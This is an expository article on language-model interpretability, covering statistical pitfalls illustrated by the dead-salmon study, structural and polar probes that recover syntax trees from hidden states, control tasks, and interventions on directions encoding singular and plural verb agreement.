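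So the near-right angles don't require a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their theory covers word2vec-style embeddings but not transformer training, and they excluded candidate words with several meanings. The theory also starts from the observation that related words occur together, so it explains how text statistics produce the geometry but not why people write that way.

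### Dead salmons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such problems affect the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty finds an effect by chance when there is none.

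The paper repeats the test on a BERT model with random weights. It runs the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the hidden states in each layer and finds the principal components. Several components correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe also predicted this with some success. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the individual correlations. The probe probably succeeded for a different reason, which is that even random weights pass on information about which words were in the input. Neither result means that the network had learned about sentiment.

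Researchers can test for a claimed mechanism by running the same analysis on random versions of the model or labels that cannot contain it. Twenty random versions can be enough, because the probability of the real result beating all of them by chance is 1/21, just under 0.05. The type of randomisation has to match the claim. Random weights test whether training produced a pattern, and shuffled labels test whether the pattern depends on the categories. Randomly rotating the hidden states can show that a result depends on particular coordinates, but it cannot test a claim about angles, because rotation preserves them.

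Better baselines don't help when the measured quantity isn't what the claim is about, as when a score that rises with similarity between words is used as evidence for separate properties such as "has fur". They also don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the measurements equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability, and neither do more measurements of the same kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends either restricting which explanations are admissible or asking questions for which the explanations predict different answers, usually through more targeted interventions. For "has fur", researchers could change the proposed direction inside a model and check whether the model's answers about fur change while its answers about size and habitat stay the same.

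## Syntax trees recovered from distances between words

A direction for "has fur" or "animal" describes a single word, but a sentence also has a structure, which linguists can describe with a dependency tree. A model that ignored this structure would often predict badly. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the best-known work in this area, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one with no food. A model that connects "was" with "chef" will predict that the chef stocks up on ingredients rather than looks for another store.

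Language models receive no syntax trees during training. But Hewitt and Manning (2019) reported in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* that the distances between a sentence's hidden states are enough to reconstruct most of its tree.

### From a tree to distances and back

In "The cat that the fox chases moves", the main verb is "moves" and its subject is "cat". The verb "chases" depends on "cat", because the clause "that the fox chases" describes the cat. "That" and "fox" depend on "chases", and each "the" depends on its noun. For five pairs of words, the distances in the sentence and in the tree are:

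| Pair | Words apart | Links apart |
|---|---|---|
| cat, moves | 5 | 1 |
| cat, chases | 4 | 1 |
| fox, chases | 1 | 1 |
| chases, moves | 1 | 2 |
| fox, moves | 2 | 3 |

The link distances determine the tree, since two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. If the distances between hidden states matched the link distances, the vectors would contain the whole tree. Hidden states contain much else besides syntax, however, so Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map B that keeps only the relevant part. The structural probe predicts the number of links between words i and j as the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

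|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the numbers in B, to minimise

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² |

Here s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d(i, j) is the true number of links between words i and j. A sentence of |s| words has |s|² pairs, so dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating the sum. The same B has to work for every sentence.

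A perfect map could send "moves" to (0, 0, 0), "cat" to (1, 0, 0), "chases" to (1, 1, 0) and "fox" to (1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "fox" to "moves" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and from "cat" to "moves" it is 1. This works because each link has its own dimension, and any tree can be mapped into a space this way.

Unsquared distances could not match the distances in the tree. "The", "chases" and "moves" are each one link from "cat" and two links from each other. Two points at distance 1 from "cat" and distance 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances gave better results but did not settle why. This constraint is probably part of the reason.

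The probe predicts fractional distances, so a further step turns them into a tree. Suppose it predicts 0.9 for "cat" and "chases", 1.1 for "fox" and "chases", 1.4 for "cat" and "moves", and more for the other pairs of these four words. The program links pairs from closest to farthest, skipping any pair that existing links already connect, until all the words are connected. The result is a minimum spanning tree, the tree with the smallest total distance. Here it has the three correct links, although none of the predictions was exactly 1.

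The score is the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree. A second probe is used to find the direction of each link. It matches |Bhᵢ|² to a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. In each linked pair, the deeper word depends on the other.

### Scores against untrained vectors

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated *Wall Street Journal* text. Linking each word to the next one already gets about half of the links right. In the example sentence, it gets three out of six: "The" with "cat", "the" with "fox", and "fox" with "chases".

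| Vectors | True links recovered | Rank correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| The same, after an untrained context layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

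The untrained layer is the most useful baseline because it has the same design as ELMo's first layer but random weights. Its trees were mostly simple variations on linking each word to the next. Training the layer raises ELMo's score by about 17 percentage points. BERT scores higher still, but the comparison doesn't include an untrained version of BERT.

With BERT-large, the depth probe correctly identified the word at the top of the syntax tree for 90% of sentences, compared with 64% for the untrained layer. Hidden states in BERT-large have 1,024 numbers, but the distance probe's accuracy stopped improving once B mapped them to 64 or 128 numbers.

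Hewitt and Manning point out that a neural network trained to parse from the same hidden states would almost certainly recover more links. They chose a weak probe because they wanted to test a specific claim about the geometry of the space.

### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe trained on thousands of annotated sentences may learn grammar that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this risk with control tasks, in which every word in the vocabulary keeps one random label wherever it occurs. In the control for dependency links, one word might always attach to the first word of the sentence, another to the last, and a third to itself. Because these rules are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the rule for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on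 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer learned the arbitrary attachment rules slightly better than it learned English grammar. This shows how much the probe could memorise, but it doesn't show that the probe solved the real task by memorising. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6 and reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, mostly didn't help.

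Control tasks can also change how layers compare. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer just because individual words are easier to recognise there.

These probes choose one word for each word to attach to, whereas a structural probe has to fit all the distances in a sentence with a single map, so their results don't apply directly to structural probes. Hewitt and Manning's own baselines are more relevant. The structural probe recovered only 27% of links from ELMo's context-free vectors, which identify each word well, so it evidently can't build trees from word identity alone.

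A syntax probe could still use word identity and meaning. In "The dog chased the ball", it might link "dog" and "chased" because dogs often chase things. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested this in 2021 with "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, which keep the grammatical words and endings but replace the other words with invented ones, as in "The blick that the dax florps zims". The probes performed worse on these sentences, which suggests that they had relied partly on meaning. However, the invented words are also unfamiliar to the language model, so some of the loss may come from the model's hidden states rather than the probe.

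Shen and colleagues approached the same problem in reverse, reconstructing hidden states from known properties of the words. If removing a property makes the reconstruction worse, that property contributes information the others don't. Syntactic and lexical properties each contributed information of their own. But the syntactic properties included word position and sentence length as well as a word's place in the tree, so this result alone doesn't isolate the contribution of tree structure.

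### Which tree is the right one?

A probe's score also depends on how linguists drew the trees. In "The cat has slept on the sofa", Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, treats "slept" as the top word. "Has" and "sofa" depend on "slept", and "on" depends on "sofa". Another common analysis puts "has" at the top, with "cat" and "slept" below it, "on" below "slept", and "sofa" below "on". Ignoring direction, the two trees share four of their six links, so a probe that recovered the first tree perfectly would score only 67% against the second.

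Hewitt and Manning hoped to avoid some of these decisions by predicting distances, since the distance between two words doesn't specify which one depends on the other. This only partly works, because the choice of main word also changes which pairs are linked. For example, if "has" is the main word, "cat" is one link from "has" and two from "slept", but these distances are swapped if "slept" is the main word.

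Researchers have obtained different results from the same models by changing the annotation scheme. One scheme may score higher because its trees are easier to recover, rather than because the model favours one linguistic theory, since the length of links and the depth of words both affect a probe's accuracy. In the example, the longest link spans three words in the first tree and two in the second, while the deepest word is two links from the top in the first tree and four in the second.

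### Adding the type and direction of each link

Distances alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because each noun is one link from the verb in both sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the angle of the difference vector hᵢ − hⱼ supplies the missing information. Their polar probe learns one map B with two aims. It keeps the distance loss of the structural probe and adds an angular loss, which gets ten times the weight:

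mean of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

Here s and s′ are the difference vectors of two links, and t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. Training therefore makes the vectors of all subject links point the same way, at right angles to those of object links.

To classify a new link, the program compares the link's mapped difference vector with the average vector for each link type and chooses the type with the largest absolute cosine. The sign of that cosine gives the link's direction. For example, if the averages use verb minus subject, a positive cosine for "chases" minus "cat" means that "cat" depends on "chases".

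With hidden states from layer 16, the polar probe correctly identified the link, its type and its direction in 70.2% of cases for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. It found the links themselves about as well as the structural probe.

A separate test measures how well the angles distinguish links of the same type from links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, but the raw hidden states already scored 80%. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the raw states score this high because words of the same part of speech lie close together, so a verb minus a noun already differs from a noun minus an article. The additional 15 points are better evidence of grammatical relations. The probe scored 50% on a randomly initialised model.

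The team also compared short sentences with longer versions, such as "The book fascinates my teacher" and "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a plot of two principal components of the probe's output, the words of the main clause kept nearly the same positions when the extra clauses were added. This suggests a consistent encoding, although such a plot can hide errors in the other dimensions.

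### Short links are easier than long ones

Most grammatical links are short, so an average score over newspaper or web text can hide systematic failures. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the structural and polar probes on ordinary web text and on 80,000 constructed sentences that varied one factor at a time.

Adverbs placed between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", varied the distance between the two. A distance of three words reduced the share of correct subject-verb links by 40 percentage points. The sentence has no other noun that could be the subject, so confusion between nouns can't have caused the drop.

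In the web text, accuracy also fell for links deeper in the tree, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than the raw hidden states. Accuracy fell with depth in constructed sentences too, such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where every subject is next to its verb. Accuracy was higher for the first and last clauses than for those in the middle.

When link depth and word distance conflict, distance matters more. "The cat that the fox chases moves" has a deep link between two neighbours, "fox" and "chases", and a shallow link between "cat" and "moves", which are five words apart. In sentences of this kind, the probes recovered the inner link more often than the outer one. For the innermost link, which always joins neighbours, the raw hidden states did as well as the trained probes.

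A single prepositional phrase could also cause errors in the polar probe. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet" and to miss the link between "to" and "cabinet". *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had shown four sentences in which BERT-large kept the subject and verb close despite several nouns in between. Results on the constructed sentences suggest that those examples were unusually favourable, or at least unrepresentative of models that process text only from left to right. BERT, which also uses the words to the right, did somewhat better on the constructed sentences.

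The probe made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. In "The mouse by the cat moves", either noun could agree with "moves", but in "The mouse by the cats moves", only "mouse" can. The probe also made more mistakes when the verb did not agree with its subject. Agreement therefore seems to help the probe, so the recovered tree may partly depend on the verb ending that a tree is supposed to explain.

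The predictability of individual words had little effect. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep ones. The Jabberwocky results don't necessarily contradict this, because an unlikely combination of familiar words differs from a sentence of invented words.

The errors may come from the probe or from the model. Links between neighbouring words dominate the probe's training data, which could bias it towards short links even if the model encodes long ones equally well. The model could also encode syntax in a curved shape that no linear map can recover, or it could lack the correct structure. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

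### Why some grammatical relations score higher

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each of the 42 relations in the Penn Treebank separately. The passive auxiliary, as in "was eaten", and fixed expressions such as "up to" were among the easiest for a probe on BERT-base. Links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", were among the hardest.

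Frequency doesn't explain the difference, because the development data contain about as many passive auxiliaries (286) as such adverbial clauses (293). It isn't obvious that linguistic theory explains it either. Objects generally scored higher than subjects, which fits a traditional distinction between a verb's internal and external arguments. But 90% of objects are within four words of the verb, while 90% of subjects are within seven, so distance could account for much of the gap between them.

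Vigneaux and colleagues used a regression to separate distance from a second factor, the diversity of the head words (the words on which others depend). The usual measure of diversity is entropy, which is 0 if a relation always has the same head and 1 if it has two equally common heads. Their version also takes into account how similar the heads are:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of links with head x, and Z(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the two words' static embeddings, with negative values set to zero. Two equally common heads with a similarity of 0 give H = 1. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for each head and H is only 0.15, so two near-synonyms count as little more than one head.

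For BERT-base, the fitted equation was

score = 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 m + 0.163 v

where m is the mean and v the standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance. Doubling every distance in a relation raises m by ln 2, or 0.69, and lowers the predicted score by about 17 percentage points. Raising H by 1 lowers it by about 8. The positive sign of v has a simple explanation, which is that a relation with more varied distances includes more short links for the same mean.

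The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between relations. The main effects had the same direction in four other models, from GPT-2 to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The diversity of the dependent words had no comparable effect. Distance matters less for some relations than for others. For example, accuracy barely declined with distance for clauses that serve as objects, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies".

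The subject relation is the same whichever verb is involved, so an abstract encoding of it should not become harder to read when the verbs are more varied. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of H as a measure of how limited abstraction is in language models. But the effect could also reflect a limitation of the probe, which has to remove the differences between head words with one linear map and has more differences to remove when the heads are more varied.

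In a control experiment, the same analysis recovered 9.3% of links from a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order, compared with 81.5% from BERT-base. The effect of distance also disappeared. Information about which words occur in the same sentence is evidently not enough to produce the tree geometry.

This control is less informative about syntax itself, because shuffling removes word order along with grammar. Linking neighbouring words would recover about half of the links without any grammar, but the shuffled model doesn't even let the probe identify which words are neighbours. The probe's score on this model is about what random trees would get, since a random tree over 21 words contains any given link with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The score is surprisingly low, given that ELMo's context-free vectors also contain no word order and still reached 27%.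 A more direct control would train a model on text that keeps the usual distances between words but disrupts the grammatical relations.

### Brackets: a test of whether the geometry matters

None of these scores shows that a model relies on the distances to predict words. Vigneaux and colleagues say this remains unproven for the encoding their probes detect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using an artificial language in which the correct structure is always known.

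Its sentences are strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket, so after ([{ the only valid closing bracket is }. The depth, or number of open brackets, runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 through this string. As in a sentence with embedded clauses, the correct choice can depend on a symbol far back. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and the main version used hidden states of 64 numbers. With 20 types of bracket, they were at least 98% accurate even when the matching bracket was ten or more positions away.

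Probes could predict depth and tree distance from the hidden states to some extent. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions the probes had found. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in versions of the task with more bracket types or deeper nesting. For tree distance, the effect on accuracy depended on how many dimensions they removed.

| Dimensions removed, out of 64 | Loss of accuracy, probe's distance directions | Loss of accuracy, random directions |
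|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing up to eight of the directions in which the probe found distance information was nearly harmless. It did far less damage than removing random directions, presumably because random directions overlap more with those that encode the type of bracket. Removing 16 or more caused substantial losses, though these varied a lot between runs.

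Attention had a much clearer effect. In the second layer, about 98% of the attention weight from a closing bracket went to the matching opening bracket. Masking that link reduced accuracy by 0.967 on the harder versions, compared with 0.014 for a random link. The team also changed an opening bracket to the wrong type and copied hidden states from the correct run into the faulty one. Copying a state at the closing bracket restored the right answer only if the state came from after the second attention step, so the model retrieves the bracket type in that step.

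The contrast between geometry and attention is less sharp than it appears from these numbers. The distance probe was weak, with a correlation of only 0.35 between predicted and true distances, so its directions may have missed much of the information. The probes also read the output of the last layer. If the researchers removed the directions there too, as their description suggests, the second attention step had already retrieved the bracket, so the removal could not affect that retrieval.

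Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports this concern. They removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry as an input. They don't report the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, which would show whether the probe's directions matter more than others. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that the model ignores the geometry.

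A small pilot study applied the approach to subject-verb agreement. A new transformer of the same size learned to choose the form of the final verb in template sentences with one subject and up to three prepositional phrases. The nouns were randomly singular or plural. The model was more than 99% accurate regardless of the number of phrases. Masking the attention link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model also used the first layer, and accuracy fell sharply only when the links in both layers were masked.

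The pilot confirms that these models find the subject through attention. It provides less evidence about the tree geometry, because the researchers reported how well probes could predict the subject's number and the count of intervening nouns, but not what happened when they removed the directions the probes used.

Sharma and colleagues point out that a two-layer model with one head may not represent larger models, and that tasks with a single matching item favour a single attention link. *Decodability is Not Causality* used a larger model, with 9 billion parameters, but tested a probe for truthfulness, not syntax. To test the tree geometry in a large model, researchers would need to erase it before the relevant attention step, then check whether the model still assigns a higher probability to "moves" than to "move" after "The cat that the foxes chase".

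## Singular and plural: a direction that controls verb agreement

English number has only two values, and it shows in the form of the next verb. Researchers have found directions for singular and plural in models' hidden states and, by altering them, made the models choose the other verb form. They have not yet done this with dependency trees. A tree involves every word of a sentence, so it is hard to change one inside a model without damaging anything else.

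Verb agreement suits such experiments well because English speakers rarely disagree about whether "keys" is plural, and checking the model only requires comparing the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are". Sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are" also show whether the model makes the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. Tal Linzen and colleagues introduced this test for neural language models in 2016. A model that passes must have the subject's number available in some form, but the test doesn't reveal what form.

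### From correcting a state to erasing a property

In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read the subject's number from the states of an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state from word to word. When they nudged the state in the direction that brought the probe's answer closer to correct, the network chose the correct verb form more often. This was early evidence that a direction found by a probe could influence the verb, although it didn't show that the network normally relied on that direction.

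In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues took the opposite approach with amnesic probing, the erasure test described earlier. They erased a property, such as part of speech, from BERT and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions, since removing anything may do some harm. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor predictor of how much damage erasing it did.

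Karim Lasri and colleagues argued in 2022 that to test whether a model relies on a property, researchers should use a task the model cannot do without it. They chose verb agreement, which depends on grammatical number. Erasing number from BERT's hidden states made the model worse at agreement. They also found that BERT encodes number differently on nouns and verbs, so a direction learned from nouns may not work on verbs.

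Erasing the subject's number should make the model guess, and so get about half of the verbs right. But unrelated damage may also make it guess, so this result would not by itself show that the model uses the subject's number to choose verbs. Turning singular into plural gives a more specific prediction, that the model will choose the wrong verb nearly every time.

### Reflecting a hidden state

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this prediction on BERT. They looked for a number subspace, a small set of directions b₁ to bₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The coordinate of a hidden state h along one of them is

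λⱼ = h · bⱼ

and the intervention replaces h with

h̃ = h − α (λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

With α = 1, this is a projection, the usual erasure applied to several directions at once. With α = 2, it is a reflection, which reverses the signs of the number coordinates.

In a two-dimensional space with a single number direction, b = (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state h = (2, 1) has the coordinate λ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along b. Erasing this coordinate gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to b. Reflecting it gives (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), whose coordinate is −2. Both operations leave the part of h at right angles to b unchanged.

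Hao and Linzen found the directions with iterative nullspace projection, the same erasure method as in amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones and took its weight vector as b₁. Then they erased b₁ from all the vectors, trained a new probe on what was left to get b₂, and so on. Their main results use eight directions out of 768 and α = 5, the settings with the largest effect. In the example, α = 5 would move the coordinate from 2 to −8, well beyond its mirror image at −2, so these hidden states may be unlike any that BERT normally produces. Smaller values of α had weaker effects but followed the same overall pattern.

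### Where BERT keeps the subject's number

The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire [blank] happy", and BERT had to fill the blank with "is" or "are". Without intervention, it was right 91.7% of the time. When Hao and Linzen altered the hidden states of all words at layer 8, it was wrong 84.6% of the time. If singular and plural subjects were equally common in the test set, at least 69% of each must have got the wrong verb, so the intervention worked in both directions. Earlier interventions of this kind had changed accuracy by at most about 35 percentage points.

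The effect depended on the layer, the word and the type of sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, while in "The author that admires the teachers", the verb "admires" shows it too.

| Sentences | Layers | Altered positions | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the subject shows its number | 0 to 6 | Subject alone, or all words | Near 0 |
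| Inner verb also shows it | All | Subject alone, or subject and inner verb | Unchanged |
| Both types | 8 | Subject alone | 57.5% |
| Both types | 8 | All words | 15.4% |
| Both types | 10 to 12 | Subject alone, or all words | Unchanged |
| Both types | 12 | Main verb, with directions learned there | 7.6% |

In the first type of sentence, number stays at the subject through most of the model. In the second, BERT spreads it over several positions, so altering the subject and the inner verb together still leaves enough copies elsewhere for the main verb to agree. By the last layers, only the main verb's position matters. Directions learned from subjects fail at that position, which fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. Hao and Linzen got similar results with 25 other versions of BERT trained from different random starts.

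They also checked for side effects by altering words other than nouns and verbs. Altering these words along the number directions didn't make BERT worse at predicting them, while altering them along eight random directions multiplied the perplexity by 53 on average. The contrast may exaggerate how selective the intervention is, because the formula multiplies a word's own coordinates, and a word with number coordinates near zero hardly changes. Eight random directions account for 8/768 of a vector's squared length on average, so with α = 5 the change is about half as long as the vector. A change of equal size along the number directions would have been a fairer comparison.

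Hao and Linzen conclude that the linear encoding determines which verb form BERT predicts. That is reasonable for the sentences they tested, but they note that these sentences all follow one template, and that in ordinary text the topic or familiar word combinations may also affect the verb.

### One axis in six models

BERT fills in blanks, and it is small by today's standards. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for an agreement direction in six models that generate text, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The prompts were beginnings of sentences such as "The key to the cabinets", in which the second noun always had the opposite number to the subject. The score for a prompt was

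f = (are + were) − (is + was)

where each word stands for the model's score for it as the next token.

Schiffman's method ranks directions without a probe by combining two measurements at the last token of the prompt: how much the hidden states vary in each direction across prompts, and how strongly a small change in that direction would alter f. A direction ranks high only if both are large. In each model, one direction in a late layer far outranked all the others.

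The table gives the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher score than a singular one. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the model always gives the wrong number the higher score.

| Model | Layer | Unaltered | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
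| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Schiffman reflected the hidden states about their mean μ instead of about zero:

h̃ = h − 2 [(h − μ) · q] q

where q is the axis. The difference matters if singular and plural don't lie on opposite sides of zero. If singular prompts have a coordinate of 1 and plural prompts 5, reflecting 5 about zero gives −5, which is far from anything normal. Reflecting it about the mean of 3 gives 1, the usual singular value. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

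The values in the "axis removed" column are surprisingly low. They would be close to 0.5 if the rest of the hidden state held no information about number, but they are far lower. This is probably because the second noun in the prompts always has the wrong number, and without the axis the models seem to make the verb agree with that noun. This would also explain why agreement improves when only the axis is left. So the rest of the hidden state does hold information about number, but apparently about the wrong noun.

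It is less certain that the axis represents the number of the subject. Schiffman measured it just before the verb and close to the output, where it could equally well represent "a plural verb comes next". In GPT-2 Large, the chosen state is the last one, and the scores are dot products with it, so some direction there must control f by arithmetic alone. One control is evidence against a purely arithmetical result in general. Keeping only the direction given by the unembedding vectors of the four verbs was enough to preserve agreement, but removing that direction did not destroy agreement.

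Schiffman also applied the reflection while the models wrote longer texts. GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal", and LLaMA-3.1 wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides". The procedure adjusts its strength at each step until "is" and "are" trade places, so it is guaranteed to produce errors with these verbs if it works as intended. The errors with "have" are more interesting because that verb was not used to find the axis.

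To compare models, Schiffman correlated their coordinates on the same prompts. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 for the other pairs. Any two models that separate singular from plural will show some correlation, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural. The same prompts therefore also tend to be more clearly singular or plural across models.

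### The same number features in several languages

If a model represents plural as a grammatical category, and not just as a property of certain English words, one might expect it to use the same representation for other languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested this in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of each model, and a separate probe for each combination of language and grammatical property, such as plural in Turkish. They then picked the 32 dictionary entries that most influenced each probe's output.

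Up to half of these entries were the same across languages, and the overlap was larger for widespread properties such as number. Entries that mattered in at least two languages counted as multilingual. In Llama, removing all of these reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, and removing only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%. The overlap was similar in both models, so it doesn't seem to require balanced training data.

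Some entries are shared between properties. On average, two property values shared about 14% of their multilingual entries, but singular and masculine shared 41%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this overlap to words that express both, such as French "il". The probes also took the sum of all hidden states in a sentence as input. They can detect that a sentence contains plural words, but agreement requires knowing which word is the subject.

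To test the effect on behaviour, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single dictionary entry to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the number, tense or gender of the translation, and it rarely affected the other two properties. For some properties, however, one entry was often not enough, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some entries that strongly affected a probe had no comparable effect on the generated text.

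A feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in the unembedding matrix of Pythia-70m also favours plural verbs in several languages, including English "are" and "have", French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno".

### Is singular just the absence of plural?

Linguists disagree about how to describe a two-way contrast such as singular and plural. In a binary analysis, "keys" is [+plural] and "key" is [−plural], and grammatical rules can refer to either value. In a privative analysis, "keys" has the feature [plural] and "key" lacks it. Rules can then refer to plural but not singular, and the singular verb is the default, used when nothing requires a plural one.

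The main argument for the privative analysis is that the singular is the default. English uses a singular verb even when the subject is a clause, which has no number, as in "That they left early was a mistake". Joseph Greenberg observed in 1963 that when a language suspends agreement because of word order, the verb comes first and is singular. The colloquial "There's two men at the door" is similar.

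But some words appear to require a singular. "Each" goes with "key" but not with "keys" or "water", although "water" also lacks a plural feature and takes a singular verb. A privative analysis needs a further distinction to explain this, such as whether a noun is countable. The plural is also not more complex than the singular in every respect. English adds an ending to plural nouns but to singular verbs ("the key opens", "the keys open"), and the meaning of a plural can include one, since a parent with one child will answer yes to "Do you have children?"

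Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that language models represent number privatively. They measured how strongly the model preferred singular verbs after each phrase in pairs such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". Then they changed one dictionary entry's value in one phrase to its value in the other. An intervention's strength is the share of the gap in preference that it closes. For example, if the preference is 1 after the singular subject and −1 after the plural one, and removing the plural entry raises −1 to −0.2, the strength is 0.8/2 = 0.4.

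They searched the input embeddings of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B. Almost all of the noun entries that passed their tests were active on plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, was active on singular nouns. The table shows the strongest entry in each model for the relative-clause sentences above.

| Model | Removing the plural entry from a plural subject | Adding it to a singular subject |
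|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The models thus share the shortage of singular entries, but not the difference in strength, which is reversed in Llama.

Pythia's later layers also have features for both singular and plural. One promotes singular verbs by default, and plural subjects lead to plural verbs mainly by suppressing it. This fits a singular default, but the default has its own feature. Shortly after the subject, a singular and a plural feature compete, which looks more like a binary contrast. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features for singular nouns in a set of longer sentences.

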